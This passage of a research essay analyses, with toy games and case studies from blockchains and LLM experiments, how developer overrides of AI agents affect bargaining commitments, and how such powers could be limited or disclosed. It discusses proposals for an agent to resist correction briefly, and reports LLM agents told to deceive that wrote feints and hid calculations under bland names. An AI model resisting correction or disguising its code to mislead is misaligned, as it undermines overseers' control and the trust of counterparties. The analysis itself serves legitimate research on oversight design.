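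Partial disclosure can help both sides. Suppose, for illustration, that a buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 and the product costs nothing to make. If all buyers stay silent, the seller charges 5 and half of them buy. If buyers instead say only whether their value is above or below 5, the seller still charges the high group 5 but charges the low group 2.5. Half of the low group now buy as well, so the seller earns more and no buyer is worse off. If a buyer sent any other message, the seller would assume the highest value consistent with it.

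The override cost *c* works much like the buyer's value, although this too is an inference. A counterparty that knows *c* is 1 can lock just under 9 and leave the developer almost nothing. Suppose instead that the counterparty knows there is an override but thinks *c* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5. If it locks 6, the developer concedes only when *c* is below 4, so the counterparty gets 6 four times in five, or 4.8 on average. If it locks 8, it averages 3.2. Locking 5 gives it 5 for certain, so it locks 5, and the developer gets an even split although the override is public.

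No developer in this group gains by proving its exact cost, since the counterparty would then take nearly everything. Silence about the cost is therefore stable, though silence about the override's existence may not be. But silence about the cost doesn't protect developers if counterparties have good reason to think that overrides cost little. If more than half of developers could override their agents for almost nothing, a counterparty would do better to demand almost all 10 units and accept that some deals will fail.

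The theorem also shows only which outcomes are possible. In the paper's application to insurance, customers who can disclose medical evidence may end up better or worse off than if disclosure were impossible, depending on which equilibrium the market reaches. The result can fail when there are only a few types, each with a substantial probability, so it is of little use for the yes-or-no question of whether an override exists.

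### Showing the override only to some programs

Agents that read each other's code can disclose information conditionally, rather than staying silent or disclosing it publicly. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), each player can decide what to reveal after checking what the other players have committed to do.

In their model, each player has some private information, which they call its type, and submits a device that reads the other players' devices. The device then decides whether to disclose the player's type to each of the others, and which action to take. To sustain an agreement, all players submit devices with the same instructions:

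1. Disclose to every player whose device is the agreed one.
2. If all the devices are the agreed ones, play the agreed actions, which can depend on everyone's types.
3. If one player has submitted something else, share types with the remaining players but not with that one, and punish it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible payoffs, including all efficient ones, that leave every type of every player at least as well off as under the punishment. In earlier models without verifiable disclosure, an agreement also had to give players no reason to lie about their types. That isn't required here because a player can withhold its type but can't fake it. The theorem also assumes that players can reveal their exact types, share a trustworthy source of randomness, and submit their devices simultaneously. Its most important assumption is that the devices actually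 control what the players do.

An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), analyzes a case where ordinary disclosure fails. Two countries dispute a territory worth 1. Country 1 makes an offer, and if country 2 rejects it, they go to war. Country 2's army may be strong or weak. Inspectors who came to assess the army would also discover the location of country 2's weak point.

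Suppose, for illustration, that country 2 wins a war 70% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak, and that fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that country 2 is strong, so it offers 0.2, the least that a weak country 2 would accept. A strong country 2 rejects the offer and fights, which gives it 0.6 on average and country 1 only 0.2.

A strong country 2 could admit inspectors, and country 1 would raise its offer to 0.6. But country 1 would also attack the weak point. If country 2 loses 0.2 from the attack, it ends up with 0.4 and would rather go to war. Conditional disclosure solves this problem because country 2 admits inspectors only if country 1 has already bound itself to offer a strong opponent 0.7 and not to attack the weak point. A strong country 2 then gets 0.7 and country 1 gets 0.3, so each gets 0.1 more than it would by fighting.

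Ordinary disclosure would be enough if the inspectors could assess the army without finding its weak point. With a discretionary override, it seems impossible to reveal the reassuring fact without the dangerous one, because the same power that lets a developer stop a faulty agent and correct its action also lets the developer give in to a high demand.

This makes conditional disclosure well suited to overrides, although DiGiovanni and Clifton don't discuss them. Suppose a counterparty won't deal with an unreliable agent unless somebody can correct it, but would lock in a demand for 8 if it learned of an override. The developer's program could reveal the override only to programs that have committed to demand no more than 5. A counterparty that accepts this condition learns that the agent can be corrected, and the developer keeps its even split.

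A counterparty that reads a line of code offering to reveal an override under certain conditions has reason to suspect that there is one, so agents without overrides would have to carry the same line. DiGiovanni and Clifton recognise that sharing source code may expose information a player wants to withhold, and they suggest putting private information in a separate module. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a secure box and report only what their devices allow. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to leak anything else.

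A harder problem is that the counterparty's program may also have a developer who can override it. Once that developer has learned the secret, they can rewrite the program to lock 8. This is a case of a practical obstacle that DiGiovanni and Clifton list, the difficulty of showing that the code a player has shared really governs its behaviour. The theorem also covers only a single game, and a counterparty that keeps its word in this deal may still remember the override in the next one.

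Conditional disclosure also doesn't secure cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The theorem deals with facts a player knows before the game, such as the strength of its army. A free override creates a hidden *action*, and a developer who has truthfully disclosed the override can still use it to defect.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe a more flexible program that checks what other programs would do, so their code doesn't have to match its own. Like the program in Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium*, it simulates its opponent and sometimes cooperates without checking, which prevents an endless loop. Skipping the check makes it slightly exploitable. If it does so with 1% probability at each step and the largest payoff in the game is 10, an opponent can gain at most about 0.2 by cheating.

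### A defender with a hidden supervisor

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), by Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, more closely addresses what happens when the other side doesn't know about a human override. It models a cyber-defence agent that protects a network from an attacker. The agent may damage critical systems while trying to remove the attacker, so its operator wants it to ask for help when it is unsure. The agent can make either of two moves itself or ask a human, who sees the attacker's move and then chooses for it. The attacker doesn't know about the human and plays as if it faced only the agent.

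The paper derives conditions under which the defender prefers asking the human to acting alone. If the human always chooses well, some uncertainty about the relevant payoffs is enough. If the human chooses at random, asking is never better than acting alone, and if the human always makes the worse choice, the defender never asks. These conditions hold for any strategy the attacker might follow, so they would still hold if the attacker learned about the human and changed its strategy as a result.

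The game of chicken shows how much this can matter. This example applies the paper's set-up to the payoffs of an earlier game, and the result is not in the paper. Each side gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. Suppose the attacker thinks it faces an unsupervised agent and plays the game's symmetric equilibrium, in which each side swerves five times in six.

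| | Attacker's behaviour | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | Swerves 5/6 of the time | 2.67 |
| Supervisor the attacker doesn't know about | Swerves 5/6 of the time | 4.33 |
| Supervisor the attacker knows about | Always dares | 1 |

A hidden supervisor helps the defender because the human sees the attacker's move and always picks the best reply. But an attacker who knows about the supervisor will dare every time, confident that the human will tell the defender to swerve. The defender then does worse than it would have without a supervisor, for the same reason that a developer with a known override loses its share in the demand game.

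In other games the attacker's knowledge makes no difference or even helps the defender. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the human's best reply is to defect whatever the attacker does, so the attacker has nothing to exploit. An intruder may stay away if it knows that a human will probably catch it. So a security team might reasonably advertise its human supervisors, while a firm that expects ultimatums would rather keep quiet about its own.

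### What counterparties can already read

Some overrides are already public, so keeping quiet about them protects no one. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, for example, openly asks them not to undermine legitimate efforts to correct, retrain or shut them down. A counterparty that knows an agent runs on Claude can therefore assume that Anthropic intends to keep those powers. But the firm that runs the agent is more likely than Anthropic to step into a dispute over the price of a shipment, and the counterparty has to judge that firm's powers separately.

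The law will make some of those powers public too. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The article gives these powers to people working for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which may not be its developer.

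This duty does not apply yet. The act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law adopted in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Under the amended *Article 113*, the section containing the oversight duty applies to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agent that only negotiates purchases of office supplies would probably not count as high-risk.

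Where the duty does apply, a counterparty can infer from the law that an override exists, even if the developer says nothing. For those systems π will be close to 1, well above both thresholds, so keeping quiet about the override's existence will achieve very little. The developer also cannot lawfully remove the override to gain bargaining power. One of the act's recitals, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that oversight measures should, where appropriate, keep the system responsive to its human operator.

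But a counterparty can't learn from the article how quickly the overseers can act, who must approve an intervention, or what the overseers would lose by intervening. A deployer can still keep those details vague when negotiating over price. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, it has reason to disclose them, because a counterparty that is certain about the override will cooperate only if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that nobody will use it to defect.

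## Whether an override can be limited so that promises and refusals both hold

A developer whose counterparties will assume an override anyway can still limit what the override can do, and disclose those limits along with it. Dai's argument about promises and the worry about locked demands both rest on the assumption that the developer can step in at any time and do anything. However, promises and refusals need different limits. A promise fails when the developer takes more than its agent agreed to, but a rule against doing so may still let the developer accept less than its agent insisted on, which would make a refusal fail.

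### A game about punishment

An agent can also threaten to punish, and threats are harder to protect than refusals to trade. Another small, made-up game illustrates why.

An agent guards some property for its developer. Anyone who takes it gains 3, and the developer loses 3. Following its published code, the agent then punishes the taker, for example by suing. This costs the taker 4 and the developer 1, and doesn't bring the property back.

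| | Taker's payoff | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Taker leaves the property alone | 0 | 0 |
| Taker takes it and the agent punishes | −1 | −4 |
| Taker takes it and the developer halts the agent | 3 | −3 |

If nobody can stop the agent, the taker would lose 1 by taking the property and so leaves it alone. If the developer can halt the agent without losing anything, the taker knows that once the property is gone, the punishment would only make the developer lose another unit. The developer would therefore halt the agent, so the taker takes the property.

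Even an occasional halt can make the threat ineffective. If the taker thinks the developer will halt the agent with probability *h*, it expects 4*h* − 1 from taking the property, which is positive once *h* exceeds 25%. The promise and the refusal fail only at higher probabilities, above two thirds and 62.5% respectively.

### Limits compared in three games

The table assumes that the developer cares only about its own payoff and that each side foresees what the other will do. Its entries follow from the payoffs of the three games, not from a published paper.

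| Kind of override | Prisoner's Dilemma: does the promise hold? | Demand game: does the refusal hold? | Deterrence game: does the threat hold? | Can the developer correct a faulty agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Discretionary and free | No | No | No | Yes, at once |
| Halt-only, cancelling the deal for both sides | Yes | Yes | No | It can stop the agent but not redirect it |
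| Needs the counterparty's consent | Yes | No | No | Only if the counterparty agrees |
| Counterparty gets notice while it can still respond | Yes | No | No | Yes, after the notice |
| Costs the developer *c* | If *c* > 2 | If *c* > 2 | If *c* > 1 | Yes, but it pays only if the fault would cost the developer more than *c* |
| Takes effect only after the transaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not during the transaction |

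With no override, the agent carries out every commitment as published, including any mistakes. A free discretionary override undoes all three commitments. Counterparties again defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and lock in a demand of 8 in the demand game, and the taker now takes the property too.

The promise and the refusal both hold if the developer can only halt the agent and halting cancels the deal for both sides. The promise holds because cancelling gives the developer a payoff of only 1, and the refusal holds because a halted agent can't accept anything. This assumes that the developer can't halt the agent and then sign the deal by hand. The threat in the deterrence game still fails, because halting the agent is itself the concession.

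The threat would survive a halt if the agent punished by doing nothing. Suppose the taker must first leave a deposit of 4, which the agent returns only if nothing is missing. Halting the agent then leaves the deposit locked. But the developer also loses the power to correct a mistake, because halting an agent that wrongly suspects a theft doesn't return an innocent party's money.

Requiring the counterparty's consent to an override protects the agent's promises but not its refusals. A counterparty won't consent to a defection that would cut its payoff from 3 to 0. But an exploiter will consent when the developer wants to override the agent's refusal and accept 2, because the exploiter then gets 8 instead of nothing. A taker will also consent to the developer cancelling a punishment that would reduce the taker's payoff by 4.

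Like the visible flag described earlier, giving counterparties notice of an override protects promises but not refusals. It doesn't protect threats either, because a taker won't object to being told that its punishment has been cancelled.

An override cost works in all three games if it exceeds what the developer gains by stepping in. In the deterrence game that is only the 1 it saves by calling off the punishment. (The threshold in the demand game again rises to 5 if the counterparty can lock any demand.)

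The effect of an override cost also depends on who receives the money. If the developer owes the counterparty damages of 3 for any override, the promise is protected, because the counterparty would collect. But a counterparty that has locked 8 can waive the damages, and the developer then concedes as if the override were free. A taker would waive them too. To protect refusals and threats, the developer has to either destroy the money or owe it to somebody who gains nothing from the concession and won't sell a waiver. A cost also discourages repairs. With *c* at 2.1, a selfish developer won't correct a fault that costs it 2, even if the fault costs other people 100.

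A delay that outlasts the transaction works in every case, because by the time the override takes effect the agent has already cooperated, refused or punished. But counterparties need to see a list of pending overrides, since a developer could request one before the deal starts, timed to take effect halfway through. And in the demand game, the refusal holds only if the deal has a deadline that the counterparty can't extend. Otherwise the counterparty can outwait the delay. If the override takes two days and the demand stands for a month, the developer concedes on the third day.

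Errors go uncorrected during the delay. Suppose the delay is worth 3 units per deal to the developer, as in the demand game, and one deal in a hundred develops a fault that loses the developer 5 units an hour until somebody stops it. A two-day delay then loses an average of 2.4 units per deal, so the delay is barely worth having. If the fault loses 10 units an hour, the average loss is 4.8 units per deal, and the developer would do better without the delay.

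### Escrow, short commitments and consent

People who replied to *April 15, 2040* proposed several ways for an AI assistant to make binding agreements and still obey its user. The proposals were brief and had no formal model, so the assessment below applies the three games to them.

One suggestion was escrow, in which a simple device that nobody can override holds resources and releases them under fixed conditions. The agent stays fully correctable because the commitment is in the device. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each developer could deposit a little over 2 units, which the device returns only if that developer's agent cooperates. A developer who overrides the agent to make it defect then loses the deposit, without a court having to enforce the penalty. For some trades, it works even better to have the device hold both sides' goods and swap them once both have arrived. A developer could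 also protect a refusal with a deposit that the device destroys if the developer accepts less than 5, or protect a threat with a deposit that it destroys if a taking goes unpunished.

Escrow seems the most promising of the suggestions, but a simple device can only enforce conditions it can check, such as whether a payment arrived. It can't check whether software works as described, or whether somebody who took property had a right to it. The device could get the answer from an outside source, but then whoever controls the source effectively has an override. Somebody must also put up the deposit, which limits the size of the promise, and nobody can fix the device if it has a fault.

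Another suggestion was that the AI should resist correction only briefly, during a single indivisible action such as a purchase. This shortens the delay in the table to about a second, so the developer gives up very little control. It protects a promise if both sides perform within that second. It does much less for a refusal, because a counterparty can lock in its demand and wait for the second to pass. A threat holds only if the agent can carry it out immediately, so this works better for an automatic fine than for a lawsuit.

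The remaining suggestion was to keep the AI correctable but require every party to the agreement to consent to any override. The person who proposed it argued that correction matters mainly for catastrophic errors. The table shows that this protects promises but not refusals, and it gives the counterparty a veto over repairs. If a fault loses the developer 20 units and the counterparty nothing, the counterparty can demand almost 20 units for its consent.

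The parties can't fix this by agreeing in advance never to consent. In *Mediated Renegotiation*, Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2025) note that courts generally refuse to enforce clauses that forbid renegotiation. They quote the line "Those who make a contract, may unmake it" from a 1919 ruling in which the American judge Benjamin Cardozo struck down such a clause.

Attar and colleagues' own solution makes renegotiation too expensive instead of forbidding it. In their model, a firm wants to change a worker's terms after hiring them. When the firm makes an offer, the worker privately reports it to a mechanism, which tosses a coin to make the worker's existing terms either better or worse. Only the worker learns the result. The worker accepts the offer if the existing terms got worse and otherwise keeps them, at the firm's expense. The firm would lose so much on average that it never makes an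 offer. They show that a smart contract could run the mechanism, so nobody has to trust a go-between.

A similar lottery might discourage an exploiter from asking a developer to reopen a refusal, though the paper doesn't study that case. The proof assumes that payments can make the worker as well or as badly off as necessary, which real deposits can't do. It also deals with changes that both parties must agree to, so it offers no protection against a developer who can act alone.

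### Smart contracts with administrator keys

Developers have tried several of these limits on blockchains, with real money at stake. A smart contract is a program that a network of computers runs jointly and that can hold and pay out funds. Strangers can often read its code before they deal with it. Many contracts have an administrator key, a secret that lets its holder change the contract's settings, pause it or replace its program. Developers limit this power with multisignature wallets, which act only if enough keyholders sign, and with timelocks, which delay changes for a fixed period. These contracts are far simpler than AI agents, so they provide evidence only by analogy.

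Such overrides are common, and many have no limits. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Definition and Detection of Centralization Defects in Smart Contracts*, ran a detection tool on 244,424 Ethereum contracts and flagged 33.7% for giving a single party or source too much power. In about 30% an administrator could change important settings without any delay, and in about 30% a single key was enough to change them. Only 1.4% let a single key replace the program itself.

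These figures could be too low or too high. Lin and colleagues checked a sample of 96 contracts that the tool had passed and found problems in 14. But the tool reads only the contract's source code, so it has probably flagged some contracts whose single "owner" is a multisignature wallet.

Lamby, Zieglmeier and Ziegler (2023), in *Trusting a Smart Contract Means Trusting Its Owners*, reach much the same conclusion as Dai did about AI agents. Software can detect a privileged role, but not how carefully the people in that role guard their keys. They therefore suggest auditing the people as well as the code. They also cite an industry report that 44 hacks in 2021 used such privileges to take $1.3 billion.

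Disclosure alone didn't protect the users of cross-chain bridges, which move tokens between blockchains. Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand (2026), in *Lessons Not Learned*, catalogue 72 bridge hacks and near misses with total losses of $3.52 billion. In 29 of them, the code worked as written, and the attacker exploited the way people had set up the keys and controls. In 21 of those 29, people put their money in even though public data from before the attack already showed the weakness, and the losses came to $1.34 billion.

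In ten of the hacks, somebody stole an administrator's key or an insider misused one, taking $176 million in all. Attackers with such power tend to act fast. In four of seven hacks with known timing, they drained the bridge within an hour of changing its settings or code. At a project called DIMO, the drain came 24 seconds after a malicious upgrade, so notice would have been little use to a counterparty.

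Ahmadvand and colleagues therefore give their top rating for upgrades to a delay of at least 48 hours that nobody can bypass. Some timelocks include a role that can skip the wait, and the paper counts these as having no delay. A delay on an override also has to cover the power to remove the delay. The token project UPCX had a seven-day delay on withdrawals, but according to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), an attacker got the key for upgrading the contract in April 2025, rewrote the withdrawal function to skip the delay, and moved 18.4 million tokens in one transaction.

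A long delay is tolerable only if somebody can stop the contract in the meantime. Ahmadvand and colleagues recommend that operators separate the keys that move assets from the keys that stop the bridge, and cap how much can leave in a given period. In their model of past hacks, a cap of $1 million a day and a stop within an hour would have cut losses from $3.52 billion to $123 million. Those settings are strict, and the researchers assume the attacker can't remove them.

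This combination of a quick halt and slow changes does well in the three games. It protects the promise and the refusal for the same reasons that a halt-only override does, and the developer can stop a fault at once and repair it after the delay. It does not protect the threat, because the developer can call off a punishment with a quick halt alone.

Halts don't always work, though. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) describes a freeze in November 2025 that blocked a suspected thief's accounts within two hours. The thief had other accounts carry out transfers that the frozen ones had authorised, and 78.5% of the money was lost.

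In the same month, an attacker exploited a rounding error to steal from pools of funds run by the trading protocol Balancer. Its designers had made the power to pause each pool expire after a fixed period, so that users could eventually rely on the code alone. That period had ended for the older pools, so nobody could stop the theft. The team paused trading in the newer pools and contained the loss. Letting the power expire had made the older pools' commitment more credible, but it also left their users exposed to the theft.

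By contrast, StakeWise, another project caught up in the Balancer attack, recovered $20.7 million. Its emergency group of seven keyholders erased the stolen tokens from the thief's wallet and created new ones in an account the project controlled. The StakeWise team then started a vote to give up these powers, even though the group had just used them well.

Most of this evidence is about stolen overrides, and little of it is about developers using an override to get a better deal from a counterparty. It supports the worry that someone else might gain control of an override, but it is weaker evidence about locked demands, because the administrators weren't bargaining with anyone.

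### Overrides outside the contract's code

A contract with no administrator key can still be overridden, because the people who run the blockchain can change its records. The best-known case is The DAO, an investment fund that ran on an Ethereum smart contract and was, in effect, an escrow device. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in its code that nobody had the power to repair, and began to drain the fund. Fortune (2016) reported that no controlling authority could return the money, and that a group of friendly hackers tried to steal it back and partly succeeded.

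The remaining option was a hard fork, a change to the rules of the whole network. Before the fork, Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork*, a post for the Ethereum Foundation, that no single entity, including the foundation, could decide whether to do it. On July 20, 2016, the fork moved about 12 million ether into a recovery contract from which The DAO's investors could withdraw it. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85% of miners, who ran the network's computers, had joined the new version.

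Reading every line of The DAO's code would not have revealed this power, which was a host-level override spread across thousands of people. Using it also split the network, because a minority rejected the change and continued the original chain as Ethereum Classic, declaring that a blockchain should be free from "third party interference". Such a split is a heavy penalty for an override, one that no contract sets and no counterparty can waive, which may be why networks rarely rewrite their history.

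The Sui network used a milder version in 2025. On May 22, an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui. According to Chainflow, one of the validators that process Sui's transactions, the Sui Foundation, Cetus and a security firm coordinated an effort to freeze the money. The validators stopped accepting transactions from the attacker's two accounts, which held $162 million. At this stage the override was halt-only, because refusing a transaction leaves the money where it is.

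Validators had to vote on moving the money. The Sui Foundation excluded its own stake to remain neutral, and validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes. The resulting upgrade let a specified address act as the attacker for exactly two transactions, which sent the money to a wallet that requires four of six signatures. The foundation said nobody could use the mechanism for any other purpose.

That is true of the mechanism, but the validators could vote for another upgrade next year. Critics quoted in Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test* called the freeze a slippery slope, and others warned that regulators might compel the next one. Sui isn't unusual in having this power. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains in which 16 had working functions for freezing funds and another 19 could have added them with small changes.

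Most AI agents are easier to override than these contracts, because one company may control both the agent and the server. The DAO's miners had to persuade each other before they could override anything, but a developer that runs its own servers can act alone, and its counterparties may never find out. A developer could partly fix this by keeping the agent on its own servers but putting the deposit on a blockchain, where the developer can't move the money alone.

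### An override that only a judge can use

In his exchange with Dai, Christiano raised the idea of an agent that only a judiciary can correct. This would take the override away from everyone who stands to profit from it. It works in the three games if the judge corrects only faults, because a developer who wants to defect for 5, accept 2 or call off a punishment has no fault to point to.

Each commitment holds even if the judge makes some wrong decisions, up to the same thresholds as before. This is true even when the developer always asks for an override and loses nothing by asking. The threat is again the most fragile, and fails once the judge wrongly agrees in more than a quarter of cases.

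But when a judge enforces a refusal or a threat, both parties end up worse off than if the developer had been allowed to give in. Once the counterparty has locked 8, enforcing the refusal throws away all 10 units. Halting a punishment saves the taker 4 and the developer 1. A judge that considers only these two parties will therefore let the developer give in every time, and exploiters will know it. Ordinary courts would probably do the same, given Cardozo's view that the parties to a contract may always unmake it. The developer could also claim that the refusal was a bug, and the counterparty would support the claim. A judge that wants to protect refusals has to investigate for itself, because neither side has a reason to argue for keeping them.

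The judge is also likely to be slow. Elem and Talmon compared 52 emergency interventions on blockchains. Small groups of keyholders typically contained an incident in about 30 minutes and appointed councils in 60 to 90, but community votes took days or weeks. The councils did better than the keyholders on the paper's measure of containment, averaging 54% against 38%. The votes averaged 88%, but there were only five, and in some of them somebody else had already frozen the money. Christiano accepted that his judiciary might be slow, but a judge who takes a week to rule can't prevent damage that happens within an hour.

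The network Arbitrum divides the power to override between its Security Council, which can act quickly, and its token holders, whose votes take longer. The council froze about $30 million in cryptocurrency on October 30, 2026, a day after hackers stole it from the exchange Binance. Only a vote of the token holders can release the money, a process that Binance expected to take about 49 days, according to 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026). By December, 160.6 million tokens had been voted in favour, above the quorum of 150 million, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026).

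However, the council can do more than freeze money. It had to replace part of the network's code to move the money to a locked address, and then it restored the old code. Users have to trust the council to use this power only in emergencies, which is why Brooks (2026), in *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, saw the recovery as a test of the network's decentralization.

The people who can use an override also need oversight. On Arbitrum, token holders decide what happens to the money that the council froze. Courts have authority over both groups, since Binance promised to suspend its proposal if a court order restricts the transfer. Binance also promised to cover the council members' legal liability without limit. People who judge disputes may need such protection, but in this case the party asking for the money is providing it.

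Voters aren't a safe final authority either. In 2023 an attacker tricked the voters of Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the origin of cryptocurrency, into approving a malicious proposal. Fortune (2023) reported that the attacker then created more than a million fake votes and took over the body meant to control the system.

No arrangement ends this regress, because nobody can correct a body that has the power to correct all the others. Developers can still make capture harder by dividing the powers. A developer might keep only the power to halt a dangerous agent within minutes, which would cancel the deal for both sides, and leave every other change to a slow, independent judge. Promises and refusals to trade would then hold as long as the judge is honest and the developer can't bypass the judge through its own servers, but threats would not, because the developer could always halt a punishment.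 That loss may be acceptable, since an agent whose punishments nobody can quickly stop is dangerous whenever it punishes the wrong party.

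## What experiments show so far

No published experiment appears to have told some counterparties about a developer override and kept it from others. The available evidence comes from experiments that vary something related, such as how well agents can read each other's code or whether anyone enforces their promises, so any conclusions about overrides are inferences.

The experiment closest in design is *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents that negotiate for a user with confidential information. The counterparty is a fixed program, so the researchers could rerun a negotiation with only a sentence disclosing the information added. This sentence lowered the surplus, a normalised measure of the gain from the deal, by 0.30 to 0.32 when both runs ended in a deal and the agent hadn't already disclosed the information in the original. Across all pairs of runs, the drop was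 smaller (0.12 to 0.21) because the agent had already disclosed the information in up to 42% of the original runs. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal also fell by 11 to 18 percentage points.

So a single sentence can do a lot of harm, but the secret here was the user's and had nothing to do with an override. The counterparty was also a fixed program whose designers had decided how it would react to disclosure, so the result can't show how a counterparty that thinks about a developer's incentives would react. A side result does matter to developers who want to keep an override secret. A guard that blocked nearly all unauthorised agreements did nothing to stop disclosures, because it checked the agent's binding actions but not its messages.

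### How well models read code

Program games assume that players understand the programs they read. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, by Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner, tested whether language models do. The test used 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library, 85 of which involve chance. A model saw a strategy's code and had to predict whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

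A model might recognise a famous strategy by its name, so Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also prepared masked versions, with no comments and with meaningless class names, and obfuscated versions, in which random strings replaced almost every name. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 87.6% correct on the original code, 88% on the masked code and 84.2% on the obfuscated code. Some weaker models did well only when they reasoned step by step, which raised Mistral Small's score on the original code from 40.2% to 79.7%. Models were significantly less accurate on the programs that use chance.

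These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones presumably do better. Even 84% would be more than enough in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, where a one-in-three chance of cooperation is sufficient. Misreading the code therefore seems to be a smaller obstacle than doubt about the developer.

The difficulty with randomness may be more relevant to overrides. Whether a program tosses a coin or obeys its developer, its code alone doesn't determine what it will do. But the odds of a coin toss are usually written in the code, whereas the code for an override doesn't show how often the developer will use it. The benchmark includes no programs that take a developer's orders, so it can't show whether models would notice the line of code that allows an override.

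Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with *similar* programs, which avoids the brittleness of CliqueBot. Pairs of these programs, written without coordination, cooperated in 85.5% of their moves over ten 20-round games. After both had cooperated in a round, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. Such a program might well fail to detect an override, since one extra line barely changes how similar two programs look. CliqueBot would at least detect the line if only one side had added it.

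### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues varied how much information programs had about each other. The players were eight fixed programs rather than language models, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects and the bounded version of FairBot. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1. At transparency 0, a program gets no information about which of the eight it faces, and at transparency 1 it gets the opponent's exact identity. Levels in between are the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes.

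The researchers raised transparency in steps of 0.01 and varied how sure a program must be about its opponent before it cooperates. For each combination, they computed the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. At caution 0.8, with information about how the programs behave, every equilibrium led to mutual defection at transparency 0.47, but at 0.48 full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. At caution 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 if the information concerned the structure of the programs' code. At caution 1, cooperation required full transparency.

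The results for two of the pairings depend on an open problem about the length of proofs, and these figures assume one answer to it. If the other answer is right, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but no single threshold separates cooperation from defection.

This suggests that a little disclosure may achieve nothing, and that a counterparty who insists on certainty won't cooperate while a host-level override remains possible. But in these experiments, each program learns about the program that will actually act. A developer who can override an agent at will and without penalty can deviate undetectably, so even perfect knowledge of the agent's code wouldn't help. To pass the threshold, disclosure would have to cover what the developer can do and what it would lose by doing it.

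### Agents that keep rewriting their programs

In another experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner let agents revise their programs over the ten stages of a game. In each stage, both agents wrote a program, and the two programs then played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or of the Coin Game, in which players on a grid can hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. Each agent could read the opponent's last program before writing its next one.

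All the agents ran on the model Kimi K2, with different instructions. Some had to maximise their score, some had to do so cooperatively, and others were free to deceive. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs they wrote. The agents free to deceive tried to exploit the opponent's weaknesses most often, and only they used feints (programs written mainly to mislead) with any frequency. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences and rarely tried to exploit anyone. The paper charts these rates without printing the percentages, but it reports that only 9.9% of programs after the first stage showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

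The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost only moderately to them. In a simulation where the more successful types spread, the plain score-maximisers took over the population in the Coin Game from any starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a fully cooperative population and a fully deceptive one were both stable, so the result depended on the starting mix.

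One deceptive agent planned to reuse its opponent's helper functions so that its code would look "harmless and familiar". It also planned to hide a calculation of the opponent's next move behind a decoy. The program it submitted had no decoy but did the calculation under bland names. A developer could disguise an override branch in the same way, even in code that everyone can read.

Rewriting a program between stages resembles a developer's power to revise its agent. The programs relied on reading the opponent's code most in the first stage, and afterwards relied more on how earlier rounds had gone. Perhaps counterparties care less about code when it changes often and more about the track record of whoever changes it, which would fit Dai's argument. But simple reciprocity works well in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma anyway, so the shift may have had nothing to do with rewriting.

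The resemblance is also limited because both sides could rewrite their programs and both knew it. Neither could do so during a stage, whereas a developer with a host-level override could.

### Promises with and without enforcement

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting language models to cooperate. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were told to maximise their own points in four games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates.

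| Arrangement | Average payoff | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Partners can see each other's recent play with others | 0.32 | not measured |
| Partners can also see how those others had played | 0.23 | not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator acts for the players who delegate to it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Enforceable contracts with payments | 0.80 | 1.00 |

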